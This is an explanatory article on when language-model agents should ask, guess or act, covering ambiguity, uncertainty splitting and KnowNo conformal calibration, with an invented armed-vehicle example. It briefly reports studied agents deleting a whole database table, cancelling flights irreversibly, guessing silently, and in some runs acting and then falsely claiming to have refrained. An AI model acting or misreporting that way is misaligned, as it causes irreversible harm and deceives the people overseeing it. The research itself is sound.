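# When language-model agents should ask clarifying questions instead of acting

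## Unclear instructions and the choice to ask, guess or stop

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools or machines, such as a booking system, a company database, a programmer's terminal or a vehicle, so that its output causes actions as well as text. People direct these agents in ordinary language, which often leaves open what exactly they want. The agent can then ask, act on a guess or stop, and researchers disagree about when it should do each. The disagreement matters because an agent's mistakes are harder to undo than a chatbot's. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) stresses that a reader can throw away a bad answer, but a payment or deletion stays in effect. It cites a case from Microsoft's AI Red Team in which an agent was asked to "get rid of" a single record and deleted the whole database table.

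### From sentence to action

A language-model agent usually translates an order twice before anything happens. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes a typical system, in which the model writes a plan in steps, then turns each step into a tool call. The call is a short piece of structured text that gives the name of a function and the values it needs (which card, what amount). Ordinary software runs the call. If the tool is a machine, the call goes to a controller that moves something, as military programmes for spoken control of drones set out to do.

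A tool call must specify a particular card, flight or target, even when the user's instruction doesn't. Any detail left open is therefore settled somewhere between the instruction and the call, and the plan may not show where. In a travel-booking task studied by He and colleagues, the model's plan was sound. One step was to select an itinerary from the suggestions, and when the model executed that step unaided, it usually selected one that did not fit the request. Only 3 to 6% of those attempts ended correctly, compared with 22 or 23% when participants could step in during execution.

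### An order with six readings

Take an invented order: "Stop the truck at the north crossing." The operator (the person who gives instructions to the machine and can answer its questions) sends it to an agent in charge of an armed uncrewed vehicle. Two trucks are at the crossing, one white and one green, and "stop" has at least three meanings:

- block the truck, by parking across its road;
- disable it, by damaging the engine or the tyres;
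- destroy it, with whoever is inside.

Two trucks and three verbs make six readings. (English allows more. The operator might mean a truck that is still on its way and should come to a halt at the crossing. Six are enough.)

Suppose the agent replies that it will drive to the north crossing, take up position ahead of the white truck, stop it and report back. A model could have written this plan after weighing all six readings and settling on "disable the white truck", or without ever noticing the green truck or a second meaning of the verb. The operator can't tell which happened from the plan's wording, however fluent it is.

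People tend to trust such plans anyway. In a study by He and colleagues, 248 participants worked through six everyday tasks in simulation. The researchers scored how well each participant's trust in a plan matched its quality, from 0 to 1. Group averages ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 on the three tasks with good plans, but from 0.03 to 0.27 on the three with flawed plans, because many participants thought the flawed plans were sound. Those participants could at least have found the flaws by comparing the plan with the task description, whereas the truck plan fits its order, so the same check would not reveal a problem.

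An agent can guess silently, by picking one meaning and acting without telling anyone there was a choice, or openly, by stating its assumption. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studies agents that write long research answers and sorts their responses to incomplete requests by whether the agent asked, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing the gap. Both models behind the truck plan would fall into the last group, since the sorting uses only the request and the response. Stating an assumption is clearly better than silence when the agent is producing a document, because the reader can reject the assumption. With a vehicle, it helps only if the operator reads the assumption before the vehicle acts.

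### Doubt about the person and doubt about the world

The truck order is ambiguous because it has two or more plausible meanings. An instruction can also be underspecified, meaning it lacks information needed to carry it out correctly. If the operator hasn't said how long to hold the truck, the agent can't find out by rereading the order. Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) make the same distinction in *LHAW*, their work on long office and programming tasks.

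Incomplete and ambiguous instructions affect agents differently in tests. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents succeeded 12.5 percentage points less often when part of the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous. The benchmark estimated that with answers to the questions they raised, agents would succeed 5 points more often on incomplete goals than on ambiguous ones, though no agent in the comparison actually received answers. A plausible explanation is that missing information is easier to notice than a second meaning. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. Each task in that test has two versions, one where the agent should act and one where it should hold back. Averaged over 17 models, agents got both versions right in about 51% of the pairs built on a missing parameter and 39% of those built on an ambiguous action.

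Nobody can list in advance everything that might be missing from a request. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, contrasts a data table, which can be missing only so many columns, with a request, where the relevant context has no limit. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose catching some missing information by checking the tool's required fields. For example, "give Sarah a bonus" leaves out the amount, the reason and which Sarah is meant, and a program outside the model can detect that those fields in a payroll function are empty. The program cannot detect when the model has filled a field with a guess. It would also miss the choice between blocking and destroying if the truck agent's "stop vehicle" function takes only a vehicle number, because the function has no field for that choice.

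An agent may be unsure about the world as well as about what its operator meant. It may not know whether the white truck still runs, or whether the road will bear its own weight. The operator may not know either, but the agent might find out from a camera or a database. If the agent is unsure what the operator meant, it can always ask. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows what goes wrong when an agent confuses these two kinds of doubt. One airline agent asked a customer for a ticket number that it could have retrieved with its own tools. Another looked up all the flights, never asked what the customer meant by "later", and booked the wrong one. In 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, Li, Zhang and colleagues traced 89.1% of the information needs to the world and 10.9% to the user. The split could be quite different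 for a vehicle in a field, because customer service relies on databases and written policies, but it does show that an agent that takes every doubt to a person will ask many unnecessary questions.

Li and colleagues also give a way to compute the difference. Their system samples several interpretations of the user's goal and, for each one, a set of probabilities over the next action. It measures how spread out those probabilities are by their entropy, which is zero when one action is certain. The entropy of the pooled probabilities then splits exactly into two parts:

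total uncertainty = disagreement between interpretations + average uncertainty within an interpretation

If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the agent asks the user. If it doesn't, but the uncertainty within interpretations exceeds a separate threshold, the agent checks the relevant facts. Otherwise it acts. The agent considers asking the user first because which facts it needs to check may depend on what the user wants.

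For the truck, suppose six samples produce the six readings, each with one certain action. The total uncertainty is log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits, all of it from disagreement between readings, so the agent asks. Suppose instead that every sample reads "block the white truck" but the agent cannot tell which of two roads the truck will take. The total is then 1 bit, all of it within that one reading, so the agent checks the roads. The method's weak point is that it depends on which readings the model samples. If every sample reads "block the white truck" and the road is clear from the context, both kinds of uncertainty measure zero and the agent acts without asking, even if the order has five other readings that the model never generated. Models can also misidentify the source of their uncertainty. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, a 2025 paper, found that they tend to call the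 query ambiguous and seldom admit that they lack the ability to answer it.

### Clarification, confirmation, permission and refusal

An agent asks a clarifying question before acting to find out what an instruction means, and the answer can change what the agent does. Agents send people several other messages that look similar.

| Message | In the truck case | What the reply settles |
|---|---|---|
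| Clarifying question | "The white truck or the green one? Block, disable or destroy?" | Which action the agent takes |
| Request for confirmation | "Ready to stop the truck at the north crossing. Proceed?" | Whether the agent carries out the plan it has already chosen |
| Request for permission | "Damaging a vehicle requires your approval. Approve?" | Whether the agent has authority for that action |
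| Refusal | "I will not carry out this order." | Nothing, unless the operator gives a new order |

Software already treats requests for approval separately from clarifying questions. In Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, an agent turns to the user either when it is about to use a tool that no rule has approved in advance or when the model calls a tool for asking questions. A rule outside the model can force a request for approval, but a clarifying question depends on the model noticing that there is something to ask. Li and colleagues also separate the two, and count a confirmation that company policy requires as part of acting.

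A person can confirm a plan without noticing the ambiguity. Suppose the operator wants the green truck blocked, but the agent has settled on disabling the white one. The agent sends "Ready to stop the truck at the north crossing. Proceed?" The operator recognises his own order and says yes, so the log shows that he approved an action he didn't choose. A request for permission can fail the same way. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian use a second model to judge whether the user has explicitly authorised an action, but the answer to "did the operator authorise stopping the truck?" is yes under all six readings.

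Their remedy is to have the request name the exact action and its key details, as in "Disable the white truck by firing at its engine. Approve?" An operator who wanted the green truck blocked can then object, provided that he reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives reason to doubt that he will. Users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers caught it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers in support of a product that replaces the prompts, and the testers were not working on their own code, so the rate at which real users catch dangerous commands may be higher. Users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent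 presents for approval, which suggests that people look harder at a plan than at one command in a long series. But the danger in that study was visible in the prompt, whereas a vague confirmation doesn't show the other possible readings, so even a careful operator can't spot a misunderstanding from it.

Unlike these other responses, refusal leaves the task undone. Liu and colleagues count both a refusal and a request for clarification as correct abstention. That makes sense for a test of whether agents hold back, but an operator who needs the truck stopped will care which of the two he gets. They also require the agent to say explicitly that it is abstaining. In 17.8% of the runs where it should have abstained, the agent withheld the critical action without saying that it was declining or asking anything, which leaves the user waiting. In 2.6% it acted and then claimed to have refrained.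 Some agents cancelled a flight and only afterwards pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, when it was too late for a clarifying question to prevent the irreversible step.

### Four positions on when to ask

The proposals for when an agent should ask fall into four positions.

- It should ask when its measured uncertainty is too high, as in Li and colleagues' rule.
- It should ask when the expected gain from the answer is worth more than the interruption costs.
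- It should ask only rarely, and otherwise act on the most likely meaning.
- It should ask whenever the choice belongs to a person, however sure the model is.

Pu and colleagues supply material for two of them. They point out that each question interrupts the work, adds delay and takes a supervisor's attention, which is the reason to weigh its cost. They also find tasks where information is missing and agents reliably succeed anyway, and these favour asking rarely. (They identified these harmless gaps by running the agents and looking at the results. An agent facing a new order has no such results to consult.)

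Much of the disagreement depends on facts about models. Measured uncertainty is a good trigger only if models know when they are unsure. Calculating what an answer is worth requires the same knowledge, plus an estimate of how much harm a mistake would do. A list of choices reserved for people avoids this problem for some orders, but if the list contains "destroy" and the agent has interpreted "stop" as "disable" without saying so, the list won't make it ask. Recognising uncertainty also doesn't guarantee that a model will ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when given the question directly, and most of the experiments find that models guess.

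The operator may not be able to answer in time. A truck can clear a crossing in seconds, while the operator may be watching several vehicles over a poor radio link. An agent required to ask would then have to wait, and the truck might get away. People who want agents to ask rarely give this problem much weight, but those who reserve certain choices for people can accept the risk because they think losing a truck is better than destroying the wrong one.

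The positions also differ on who sets the rule. Li and colleagues tune their thresholds on practice tasks, so the rule depends on engineers and on what counts as success in those tasks. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian object to leaving the rule to the model, because a model can misjudge what is sensitive and an attacker can persuade it to treat a risky action as routine. They argue that the rule is often a product, legal or operational decision and belongs in an explicit configuration outside the model. In the truck example, someone with the authority to do so would have decided, before the order went out, whether an agent may ever read "stop" as "destroy" without asking.

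## Asking when measured uncertainty is too high

To make an agent ask when its measured uncertainty is too high, someone must choose a threshold. If the threshold is in bits of entropy, like the one Li and colleagues use, the agent's owner can infer little from it about how often the agent will get an order wrong. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) instead have the owner choose an acceptable failure rate, such as 15%, then use past cases to calculate how uncertain the robot must be before it asks.

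Ren and colleagues, from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, called the method KnowNo, for "know when you don't know". It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers containing the right one at a chosen rate. As far as they knew, they were the first to apply it to planning in language. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) begins his account of robots that ask for clarification with KnowNo, and lists later methods that refine its scores or limit how many questions the robot asks.

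### Turning an order into a multiple-choice question

KnowNo prompts the language model with the objects the robot has detected, the person's instruction, and some worked examples from other scenes. The model writes four possible next steps that differ in meaning. Ordinary code adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E. KnowNo then prompts the model with this list to name the correct option by a single letter.

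A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). KnowNo uses the probabilities of the five letters as scores, rather than having the robot simply take the letter the model would print. In Ren and colleagues' main example, a person says "Place the bowl in the microwave, please" when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter. Putting the plastic bowl in the microwave scores 0.44, putting the metal one in scores 0.41, and throwing the metal bowl in the landfill bin scores 0.03.

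The letters keep an option's length from affecting its score. A language model can also give the probability of a whole sentence, but it does so by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens, each below one, so every extra token lowers the result. "Put the yellow bowl and the blue bowl and the green bowl to the right of the blue block" would score badly just for being long.

Ren and colleagues tested how much this matters by running the same method on sentence probabilities, with and without a correction for length. The difference between using letters and using sentences was largest for orders with a vague number, such as "a few blocks", where the options vary most in length. With sentences, the robot kept about four of the five options on average and asked every time. With letters, it kept about two and asked in 79% of cases. When the name of an object or colour was vague and the options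 were similar in length, the robot asked in 18% of cases with letters and in 32% or 36% with sentences, depending on the length correction. Correcting for length brought no clear benefit, so the multiple-choice format may also make the model's confidence more accurate.

The "not listed" option matters for an order like "Stop the truck at the north crossing", which has six readings. The model lists four options, so every list omits at least two readings. Li and colleagues' rule would not account for them, but in KnowNo, when the operator wants a missing reading, the right answer is "an option not listed here". If the model tends to give that answer too little probability, the past cases will include examples of the mistake, which will move the threshold towards more questions.

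### Setting the threshold

Those past cases are the calibration set, situations in which a person has already marked the right option. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases for each kind of task. Labelling took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones. They drew the cases at random from a list of possible scenes and instructions, and they expected that a home robot would collect its own by asking the owner what he meant.

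Here, f(x)_y is the probability the model assigns to option y in situation x, N is the number of calibration cases, and ε is the failure rate the owner accepts. The calculation has three steps.

1. For each calibration case, take the right option y and compute its nonconformity score, s = 1 − f(x)_y. The score is high when the model gave the right answer little probability.
2. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest. The threshold q̂ is the ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉-th smallest, where the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
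3. In a new situation, keep every option that the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q̂. These options form the prediction set, C(x) = {y : f(x)_y ≥ 1 − q̂}.

If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the truck agent has 19 calibration cases and its owner accepts ε = 0.15. Then (19+1) × 0.85 = 17, so q̂ is the 17th smallest of the 19 scores. If that score is 0.72, every option with a probability of at least 0.28 stays in the prediction set. When the order about the truck arrives, the model gives 0.55 to blocking the white truck and 0.33 to blocking the green one. Both stay in the set, so the agent asks which truck the operator means. If the probabilities had been 0.80 and 0.15, only the white truck would have stayed in, and the agent would have blocked it without asking.

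The same rule applies in the microwave example, where the cut-off is 0.21. Both bowls score above it, so the robot asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?" Ren and colleagues also give scores for a scene with an apple and a dirty sponge, where a person says, "It is rotten. Can you dispose of it?" Putting the apple in the compost bin scores 0.56, and the next-highest option, putting the sponge in the landfill bin, scores 0.20. With a cut-off of 0.21, the robot would compost the apple without asking, because the sponge option falls 0.01 short.

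The agent can also act on a fairly weak favourite. With a cut-off of 0.28 and scores of 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, one option stays in, so the agent carries it out although the model gives 60% to everything else. This looks reckless if one reads the model's 0.40 as a 40% chance of being right. But the probability a model gives to a letter needn't match how often that letter is correct, and KnowNo relies on the past cases to correct for the difference. (If all five options score 0.20, none stays in. An empty set doesn't contain exactly one option either, so the agent asks.)

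### Why the error rate holds

The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that any ordering of these cases is equally likely. Twenty scenes drawn at random from the same kitchen, with the same family giving the instructions, would qualify.

The right option in the new case also has a score, but it is unknown because nobody has told the agent which option is right. Together with the 19 calibration scores, it makes 20 scores in no particular order, so it is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It is at most q̂, the 17th smallest calibration score, if it ranks among the lowest 17 of the 20, and the chance of that is 17/20, or 0.85. A right option with a score of at most q̂ has a probability of at least 1 − q̂, which is the requirement for staying in the prediction set. So the set contains the right option 85% of the time.

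*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) proves more generally that the new score is at or below the b-th smallest of n calibration scores with probability b/(n+1). Rounding up in the formula for q̂ keeps this probability at or above 1 − ε. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives an upper limit of 1 − ε + 1/(N+1) if no scores are tied. With 400 cases, average coverage (the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer) is within about a quarter of a percentage point of the target.

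This argument does not require a good model. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee holds even when the scores are pure noise, because the set becomes a random selection of answers, large enough to include the right one as often as required. Such a set is useless as a guide, and a robot with a model like that would reach its target by asking almost all the time.

A small calibration set limits how low an error rate the owner can choose. With 19 cases and ε = 0.01, the formula sets the threshold at the 20th smallest score. There are only 19 scores, so no option can be ruled out and the agent has to ask about everything. An error rate of 1% requires at least 99 cases, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the largest score.

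With a small calibration set, coverage also depends on luck. The 85% in the truck example is an average over all the sets of 19 cases the owner might have collected, but he will normally collect one and keep using it. Roughly one such set in twenty would give him a threshold whose true coverage is below 70%. This is why Ren and colleagues collect 400 cases and calibrate to a stricter error rate than the one the owner asked for. They choose the rate so that, with 99% probability over the draw of the calibration set, coverage on new cases reaches the target. For a target of 85%, the stricter error rate is about 11%, which moves the threshold from the 341st smallest score to the 357th and makes the robot ask somewhat more often.

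KnowNo relies on the person to turn coverage into task success. When the robot asks, it shows the options in the prediction set, usually rephrased as a natural question, and the person picks the right one. If the right one is "an option not listed here", the person says what the right action is. If the right option isn't in the set, the person stops the robot. As long as people answer correctly, the robot chooses the wrong action only when the set consists of a single wrong option, and it fails to complete the task only when the right option is missing from the set, which happens in at most a fraction ε of cases.

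Besides reaching the target, Ren and colleagues aim to minimize human help. If the model's probabilities are accurate, conformal prediction gives the smallest sets, on average, of any method with the same coverage. This doesn't guarantee the fewest questions, because the operator gets one question whether a set has two options or four. A method could have smaller sets on average and still interrupt the operator more often. Ren and colleagues leave directly reducing the number of interruptions to later work.

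### Plans with several steps

Sorting a table of food or clearing a room takes several decisions, and the argument above doesn't hold if the robot applies it separately to each one. What the robot sees at the third step depends on what it did at the first two, so the steps aren't exchangeable. The errors also accumulate. If a robot chose correctly 85% of the time at each of five steps, independently, it would get the whole plan right only 44% of the time. One remedy is to divide the 15% error allowance equally among the steps, 3% each, but that is usually too cautious, so the robot asks more often than it needs to.

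KnowNo treats the whole plan as a single case. Each calibration case is now a full sequence of situations, each with its right option, and the sequence's score comes from its weakest step:

f(whole plan) = the smallest of f(x)_y over the steps

Suppose the model gave the right option 0.90 at the first step, 0.60 at the second and 0.35 at the third. The plan's value is 0.35, so its nonconformity score is 0.65. The threshold comes from these plan scores by the same formula as before.

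The robot meets the situations one at a time, but it can apply the threshold without seeing the whole sequence, because the smallest of several numbers is above a cut-off exactly when all of them are. It can therefore check each step against the same cut-off as it comes, and the right option will be in the set at every step in at least 1 − ε of plans. A wrong action would take the robot into situations unlike those in its calibration sequences, which all assume that earlier steps went well. Ren and colleagues argue that this doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the first wrong action can occur only if the right option was missing from the set at that step, and that plan already counts as a failure within ε.

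Some instructions can be carried out in more than one acceptable way. Someone who asks for a soda may be happy with Coke or Sprite, so the robot doesn't need to ask which. When calibrating on such instructions, KnowNo treats the acceptable option that the model scored highest as the correct one, and the guarantee covers that option. In multi-step plans, this means that when the robot asks, the person should pick the highest-ranked acceptable option from a list the robot presents in ranked order.

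### Tests in simulation and on real robots

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with five simpler ways to decide. All of them used PaLM-2L, a Google language model of the time.

- *Simple Set* uses the same letter probabilities but takes them at face value. It adds options from the most probable down until their total passes 1 − ε.
- *Ensemble Set* does the same with the share of votes an option gets when the model answers 20 times, each time with different worked examples.
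- *Prompt Set* has the model write out which options might be correct.
- *Binary* has the model write its preferred action and then the word "Certain" or "Uncertain".
- *No Help* always takes the highest-scoring option.

In the truck example, Simple Set and KnowNo reach different decisions from the same scores of 0.80 and 0.15 and the same target of 85%. Simple Set adds the second option because 0.80 is below the target, and then asks. KnowNo drops that option because 0.15 is below the cutoff set from its 19 past cases, so it acts.

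A simulated robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls on a table, with 200 trials per method for each of three kinds of ambiguity. Some orders used a loose name for a colour or object ("the grass-colored square object"), some gave a vague number ("a handful of"), and some left out a direction ("next to the green bowl", when the person had a particular side in mind). KnowNo came closest overall to the target of 85% success, and the other methods missed it by more as the orders became more ambiguous. Prompt Set did worst, with 35% success on the orders that left out a direction.

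At that target, KnowNo asked for help in 18% of trials with loose names, 69% with missing directions and 79% with vague numbers. The owner's setting was the same in each case, but KnowNo asked more often when the model had more trouble with the orders. It needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set for the same success rate. Ensemble Set could also do well, but it needs 20 times the computation. In some scenes the model never chose the right option in 20 attempts, so no setting of ε could make Ensemble Set include it.

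The experiments on physical robots mainly compared KnowNo with Simple Set. In one task, an arm sorted toy food onto two plates according to a person's tastes, which the instruction only partly revealed. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched things, put them in drawers or threw them away. Some of its instructions were clear ("Bring me a Coke"), some were ambiguous, and some had a dangerous reading, such as the one about the bowl and the microwave. To make the comparison fair, Ren and colleagues loosened Simple Set's ε until it planned about as well as KnowNo in simulation.

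| Task | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| | No Help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| | No Help | 62% | 51% | never |

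The plans met their targets in both tasks. In the kitchen, fewer tasks succeeded than were planned correctly, because the robot's movements succeeded only about 86% of the time. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the actions it chooses. Without the loosened setting, Simple Set would have asked at 87% of the steps in the food task.

KnowNo asked for help less often than Simple Set by a useful 14 percentage points in each task, measured over steps for food sorting and over trials for the kitchen. The robot still asked a great deal, completing only 8% of food-sorting trials without a question. Much of this asking was justified, since the robot couldn't know whether a person who likes pears also likes avocado, and the model on its own planned correctly in only 41% of trials. With 50 food-sorting trials per method, chance can easily shift a success rate by six points, so the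 results can't show that the robot would hit 75% exactly.

A smaller test gave a two-armed robot only ambiguous orders, such as a request to pass a mango that didn't say which side of the table the person was on. With a target of 85%, the robot planned correctly in 84% of cases and asked in 92%. In ten trials on the real robot, it succeeded nine times and asked nine times.

One of the kitchen scenes closely resembles the truck order. A Coke and a Sprite stood on a counter with two drawers, and the person said "Put the soda in the drawer." KnowNo's prediction set contained only one option, the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot didn't ask. This was what the person meant, but Ren and colleagues attribute the match to luck and to the model's bias towards top drawers. Simple Set also kept the Coke in the middle drawer and a Sprite option, so it asked. By the definitions used so far, KnowNo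 made a silent guess. Its guarantee only limits failures to an agreed share of cases, so it allows such guesses even when an order has four plausible readings.

### Choosing an error rate instead of asking the model if it is sure

It would be much simpler to ask the model whether it is certain, as Binary does. Binary wasn't a poor method in the simulation. At some levels of success it compared well with KnowNo on the amount of help it needed. (It might do better still with a model trained for the purpose. Ren and colleagues tried to train one, an older OpenAI model, and gave up when it kept memorising the examples.)

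Binary has no setting for the error rate. An owner whose robot makes too many mistakes can rewrite the prompt and hope that "Uncertain" comes up more often, but he can't specify half as many mistakes. With KnowNo, he can lower the error tolerance, ε, which lowers the cut-off, so more options stay in and the robot asks more often. Princeton Engineering's *How do you make a robot smarter?* (2024) gives the example of a surgical robot, whose user would set a much lower error tolerance than the user of a robot that tidies a living room. Both robots could use the same model with different thresholds.

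Supporters of this position also value that the owner doesn't need to trust the model's confidence. Ren and colleagues reran the kitchen scenes, without the physical robot, on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. That model was biased toward the letters D and E over A and B, whatever the options said, which made its probabilities much less informative. It still planned correctly 87% of the time, because the calibration cases contained the same mistakes and the threshold adjusted to them. But it asked for help in 86% of trials, compared with 67% for PaLM-2L. Asking GPT-3.5 directly whether it was certain would not have given an owner comparable protection against confident mistakes.

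For this reason, the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) separates KnowNo from methods that ask for help when confidence falls below an uncalibrated threshold. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses the same formula for q̂ as KnowNo, again with an error rate set by the user, but applies it to a newer kind of model that takes images as well as text and judges which of several possible movements a robot should make.

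Derner points out that many current commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities, so the builder of an agent often can't read off the scores for A to E. This problem has grown since 2023. He can estimate the scores by having the model answer many times and counting how often it picks each option, or by asking it to state a probability for each. Conformal prediction accepts either estimate, since Angelopoulos and Bates show that it works with any score. So he can ask the model how sure it is after all, provided that he first checks its replies against cases where he knows the right answer.

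## What the statistical guarantee covers

When an owner calibrates KnowNo with ε = 0.15 for his truck agent, the 85% coverage is an average over all orders, including those the agent asks about. It doesn't guarantee an 85% chance that the agent is right when it acts without asking. The average holds only if new orders resemble the calibration cases, the list of options is adequate, the person answers correctly and the model supplies usable scores. Later methods relax some of these conditions.

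### An average over all orders

Suppose the truck agent receives 100 orders and asks about 30 of them. With ε = 0.15, the right option may be missing from the prediction set in about 15 of the 100. In the worst case the guarantee allows, all 15 misses fall among the 70 orders that the agent carries out without asking, so 21% of those actions are wrong. Some misses will probably fall among the 30 orders it asks about, where they do less harm because the operator can see that the right option is missing and stop the machine.

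If the agent asks in a share h of cases, the worst case is:

largest share of unasked actions that can be wrong = ε / (1 − h)

The limit rises as the agent asks more often, because the same 15 misses could make up a larger share of the fewer actions it takes without asking. At h = 0.75, the limit is 60%.

*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) tested KnowNo on 200 household orders with GPT-3.5. The right option was in the set for 83% of the orders, against a target of 85%, and the robot asked for clarification on 74.5% of them. Of the actions it took without asking, 58.8% were over-confident or incorrect. With the stronger GPT-4, 37.5% were. Both percentages seem to include guesses that happened to match what the person wanted, so the share of wrong actions may be lower.

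KnowNo also asked about many orders that were clear. Liang and colleagues address this by improving the model's scores before setting the threshold. A builder marks the acceptable options in 400 past tasks, and the model writes an explanation of why each was acceptable. When a new order arrives, the system finds the three most similar past instructions and adds them to the prompt with their explanations. The model lists possible actions, reasons about which ones fit the order, and then scores them. The system sets the threshold with the same formula as KnowNo. Since the right option usually scores higher than before, the threshold rises and fewer stray options pass it.

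A further test compared the methods on another 200 household orders that involved more hazards, such as a plastic tray and a hot oven. The target was again 85%.

| Model | Method | Right option included | Asked for help | Asked about clear orders | Unasked actions over-confident or incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| | Introspective planning | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
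| | The same, without a threshold | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | KnowNo | 84.5% | 94.0% | 88.5% | 27.3% |
| | Introspective planning | 85.0% | 71.5% | 9.0% | 26.3% |
| | The same, without a threshold | 91.0% | 69.0% | 0% | 16.7% |

Introspective planning asked much less often than KnowNo and almost stopped asking about clear orders. The rates in the last column look less encouraging as counts. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo's robot acted without asking in about 12 of 200 cases, and about 3 of those actions were over-confident or incorrect. With introspective planning, it acted without asking in 57 cases, and about 15 of those actions were over-confident or incorrect. With GPT-4, there were at most about 16 such errors under either method. So with introspective planning the robot did many more things correctly without asking, but it made no fewer silent guesses and mistakes. The guarantee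 permits this because it limits only the total number of misses, regardless of where they occur.

The version without a threshold is a problem for this position. The model lists the options it considers valid, and the robot asks if there are several. This version beat both conformal methods on nearly every measure, though it has no setting for the error rate. An owner could still test it on labelled cases. With GPT-4 it missed 7 times in 200, which puts its true success rate above roughly 93%, with 95% confidence, as long as future orders resemble those 200. Conformal prediction needs the same assumption. Its advantage is that the owner can choose the error rate in advance.

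An average can also hide differences between kinds of order. If 90 of the 100 orders tell the vehicle where to park and ten tell it to fire, the agent could get all ten wrong and stay within its 15 misses. The owner can calibrate each kind separately, as Ren and colleagues did for their different tasks, but each kind then needs enough labelled cases of its own to support the error rate he wants. The agent must also know which kind of order it has before it picks a threshold, and it doesn't know which kind "stop the truck" is.

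*Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets the score depend on the circumstances. In robot navigation, ordinary conformal prediction puts the same safety margin around every obstacle. This method trains a small neural network to set the margin from features such as the width of the passage, then calibrates the result on held-out cases. In simulations with faulty sensors, the robot succeeded in 91.5% of runs, compared with 87.8% for the fixed margin, and its detours added 4.5% to the path instead of 12.2%. Coverage is still guaranteed only on average, but the robot keeps more distance at doorways and corners and less in open space. A truck agent using this method might learn to keep more readings of an order open when one of them involves firing. The method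 was tested on navigation, object detection and image classification, none of which involves asking a person what an order means, so its effect on how often an agent asks for help is unknown.

### When new orders differ from the old ones

Suppose the owner collected his calibration cases on a training ground with farm trucks, and the agent now works in a town full of buses and ambulances. The threshold reflects how much probability the model gave to the right options on the training ground. If the model is confidently wrong more often in town, the right option will fall below the threshold in more than 15% of cases. A confident mistake leaves only one option in the set, so the agent won't necessarily ask for help more often, and an owner who watches only the help rate may not notice the extra mistakes.

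A new operator can have the same effect as a new place. In *ConformalNL2LTL*, Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot that must stay out of one region until it reaches a certain street "while" making a delivery. The instruction could mean that the robot must reach the street before it starts the delivery, or that it may do the two in any order. They marked the second reading as correct in their data. They warn that performance may suffer if the person who labels the calibration cases reads such instructions differently from the person who later gives them. Even if an officer labelled 400 cases consistently, always taking "stop" to mean "block", the threshold would be wrong for a successor who uses it to mean "disable".

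Moderate changes in the tasks don't always push KnowNo below its target, which was 85% here. Liang and colleagues also tested it on three altered sets of tasks while keeping the calibration from the original mixture of household orders. With GPT-4, it included the right option in 95% of cases when every order was clear, 93.5% when every order was ambiguous, and 85% of 100 scenes with unfamiliar objects and instructions. With GPT-3.5, the last figure was 80%, but a five-point shortfall could easily be chance in 100 trials. These were still tasks for the same household robot, so they are a much milder test than a move to a different setting.

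An adversary is more dangerous than a change in surroundings because an adversary can choose the cases. Someone who learns that the model tends to overlook a parked green truck can put one at every crossing. The 15% error limit applies to orders drawn in the same way as the calibration cases, not to situations chosen because the model fails in them.

Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, point to robust conformal prediction as a partial remedy. It keeps the guarantee for all conditions within a chosen statistical distance of the calibration conditions, but it requires a more cautious threshold. For example, suppose one order in ten is of a new kind on which the agent is always confidently wrong. Coverage falls from 85% to 0.9 × 85%, or 76.5%. To restore 85% overall, the agent needs 94.4% coverage on the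 familiar orders, so the owner must calibrate with ε of about 0.056 instead of 0.15, and the agent will ask more often. The owner also has to decide beforehand how much change to allow for, and an adversary has no reason to stay within that limit.

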